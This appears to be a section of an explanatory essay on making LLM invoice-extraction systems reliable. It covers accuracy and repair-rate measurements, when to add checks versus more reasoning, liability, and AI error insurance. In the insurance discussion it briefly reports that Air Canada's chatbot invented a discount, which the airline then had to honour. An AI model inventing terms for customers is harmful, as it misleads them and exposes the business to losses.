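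An accuracy figure is misleading if it leaves out documents that the system failed to finish. The data company micro1 tested how well systems extract data from 225 long documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96.2% of individual values right and Claude Opus 4.8 got 91.7%, but those figures cover only the documents each model finished, which were 112 for Gemini and 116 for Claude. Specialised extraction products finished far more. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 are older than the current generation of models, which may well finish more documents.

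A low failure rate can be misleading for a similar reason. Fronset's *A Near-Zero LLM Failure Rate Can Still Hide a Heavy Repair Load* separates attempts that fail outright from those that need a repair. In 40,876 attempts, MiniMax M2.5 failed outright only 0.4% of the time, but 34.3% of its outputs needed repair. Each repair takes a second call, which adds expense and delay. Claude Sonnet 5.5's output was usable without repair in 98.1% of attempts. Fronset sells benchmark data, so it has an interest in showing that simpler measures are inadequate, but the distinction is sound.

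### Another layer or more reasoning

Suppose that a clerk costs the company $1 per invoice, and that a higher effort setting would add 5 cents to the cost of each invoice. For 10,000 invoices, the extra reasoning costs $500 a month. If the existing checks already stop the errors that matter, the benefit is that the model makes fewer of them and the clerks get fewer invoices. The setting pays for itself if

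extra cost per invoice < reduction in the share sent to clerks × cost of a clerk's review.

Here, the share going to clerks would have to fall by more than five percentage points, for example from 25% to under 20%.

A new check has different costs. If it is ordinary code, running it may cost almost nothing, but somebody has to write and maintain it, and it will stop some correct invoices. Suppose it stops 220 invoices a month, of which 20 are wrong. Having clerks review all 220 costs $220, so leaving aside the cost of building it, the check is worthwhile if the average wrong payment would have cost the company more than $11.

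This suggests adding a check first if a program can recognise the error from information the company already has. The check is nearly always the better choice because it catches every instance of the error, which no amount of reasoning can guarantee. More reasoning is the better choice when the checks are good but the model often fails them on problems it could solve with more work. The extra reasoning then raises the share of answers that pass, while the checks maintain the guarantee.

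More reasoning is unlikely to help much with blurred scans, since it helped little with pictures in the exam by Kelly and colleagues. The company would probably gain more by asking suppliers for machine-readable invoices. Reasoning also can't find missing facts, so spending money on confirming deliveries prevents more payments for undelivered goods than any model setting.

Changing the effort setting changes the system, so the company has to recalibrate the filter and repeat its tests. The price of an agent's reasoning is also hard to predict. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* reports that agents' use of tokens and computing time varies widely between runs of the same task.

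### Who pays when the system is wrong

A reliability promise is worth more if someone pays when it fails. The model's provider usually doesn't, since the standard terms of Anthropic and OpenAI include no warranty of accuracy. A contractor who builds the whole invoice system could reasonably accept more responsibility, because the contractor controls the payment function and can test it. The contract could require the contractor to refund any payment outside the approved list and to keep the measured rate of unsupported text below 1%. It would also need to specify the inputs covered, who measures the rate, and the sample size.

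Insurance is another option, but the available policies fit this system badly. In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy for AI chatbot errors through the Lloyd's insurance market. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, it covers legal claims by customers or third parties when an AI performs below expectations because its performance has declined. If the invoice system overpays a supplier, however, the company loses its own money and no customer sues, so this kind of policy might not pay.

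The policy was also aimed more at falling performance than at individual mistakes. The Stack's *You've put AI everywhere but can you insure against AI going wrong* reports that it was unlikely to cover single incidents, and gives a rise in error rate from 5% to 15% as an example of what it would cover. The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* cites Air Canada, which had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented. Armilla said the policy would have applied if the bot's performance had fallen significantly below expectations. It might not have covered a chatbot that had always invented discounts at the same low rate.

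A trigger like this, like a high-reliability mode, depends on a measured starting point. The more reliable the system is, the harder it is to show that it has got worse. If the error rate rose from 5% to 15%, an alarm set at 11 errors in a random sample of 100 invoices would catch the rise about 90% of the time, and would go off by mistake only about 1% of the time if the rate were still 5%. If the error rate rose from one in 10,000 to three in 10,000, the company would expect three errors in a whole month's invoices instead of one, and could easily attribute the difference to chance.

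By February 2026, Armilla had raised its limit to $25 million per organization and extended its cover for generative AI and agents (FFNews, *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd's-Backed Coverage to $25M as Traditional Insurers Retreat*, 2026). By contrast, Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology* notes that AIG and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to approve broad exclusions, some of which rule out any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Older policies for technology errors might still pay, but their drafters didn't have systems with random outputs in mind. Some insurers add AI cover to an ordinary policy but cap it at a low amount. The Stack gives the example of a $5 million policy that pays at most $25,000 for AI problems.

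Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that insurers specialise. Munich Re emphasises declining model performance, which it has insured since 2018, while Armilla and parts of the Lloyd's market emphasise hallucination. Using insurers' public statements, they counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, even though the contract may be narrower, so their results give an upper limit on the cover that insurers openly offer.

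The hardest problem for insurers is that one faulty model can cause losses at thousands of companies at once. Insurance works best when losses are independent, because the premiums of customers without losses can then pay the claims of the others. An insurer can absorb one very large claim, as Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times, but it can't readily price a mistake by an AI provider that affects many customers together. Leung and colleagues regard this as the only new obstacle to insuring AI. The same correlation weakens voting between models, on a smaller scale.

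Standards for safety-critical software such as IEC 61508 don't fill the gap, because engineers have no good way to measure very low failure rates. Their engineering methods are easiest to apply to the parts of the invoice system that contain no language model. The payment function may be a few hundred lines of code, which an auditor can read in a day and a programmer might be able to prove correct. If a contractor, an insurer and a regulator all have to rely on one component, the payment function is the most suitable, and the company has good reason to use it to control its most expensive errors.
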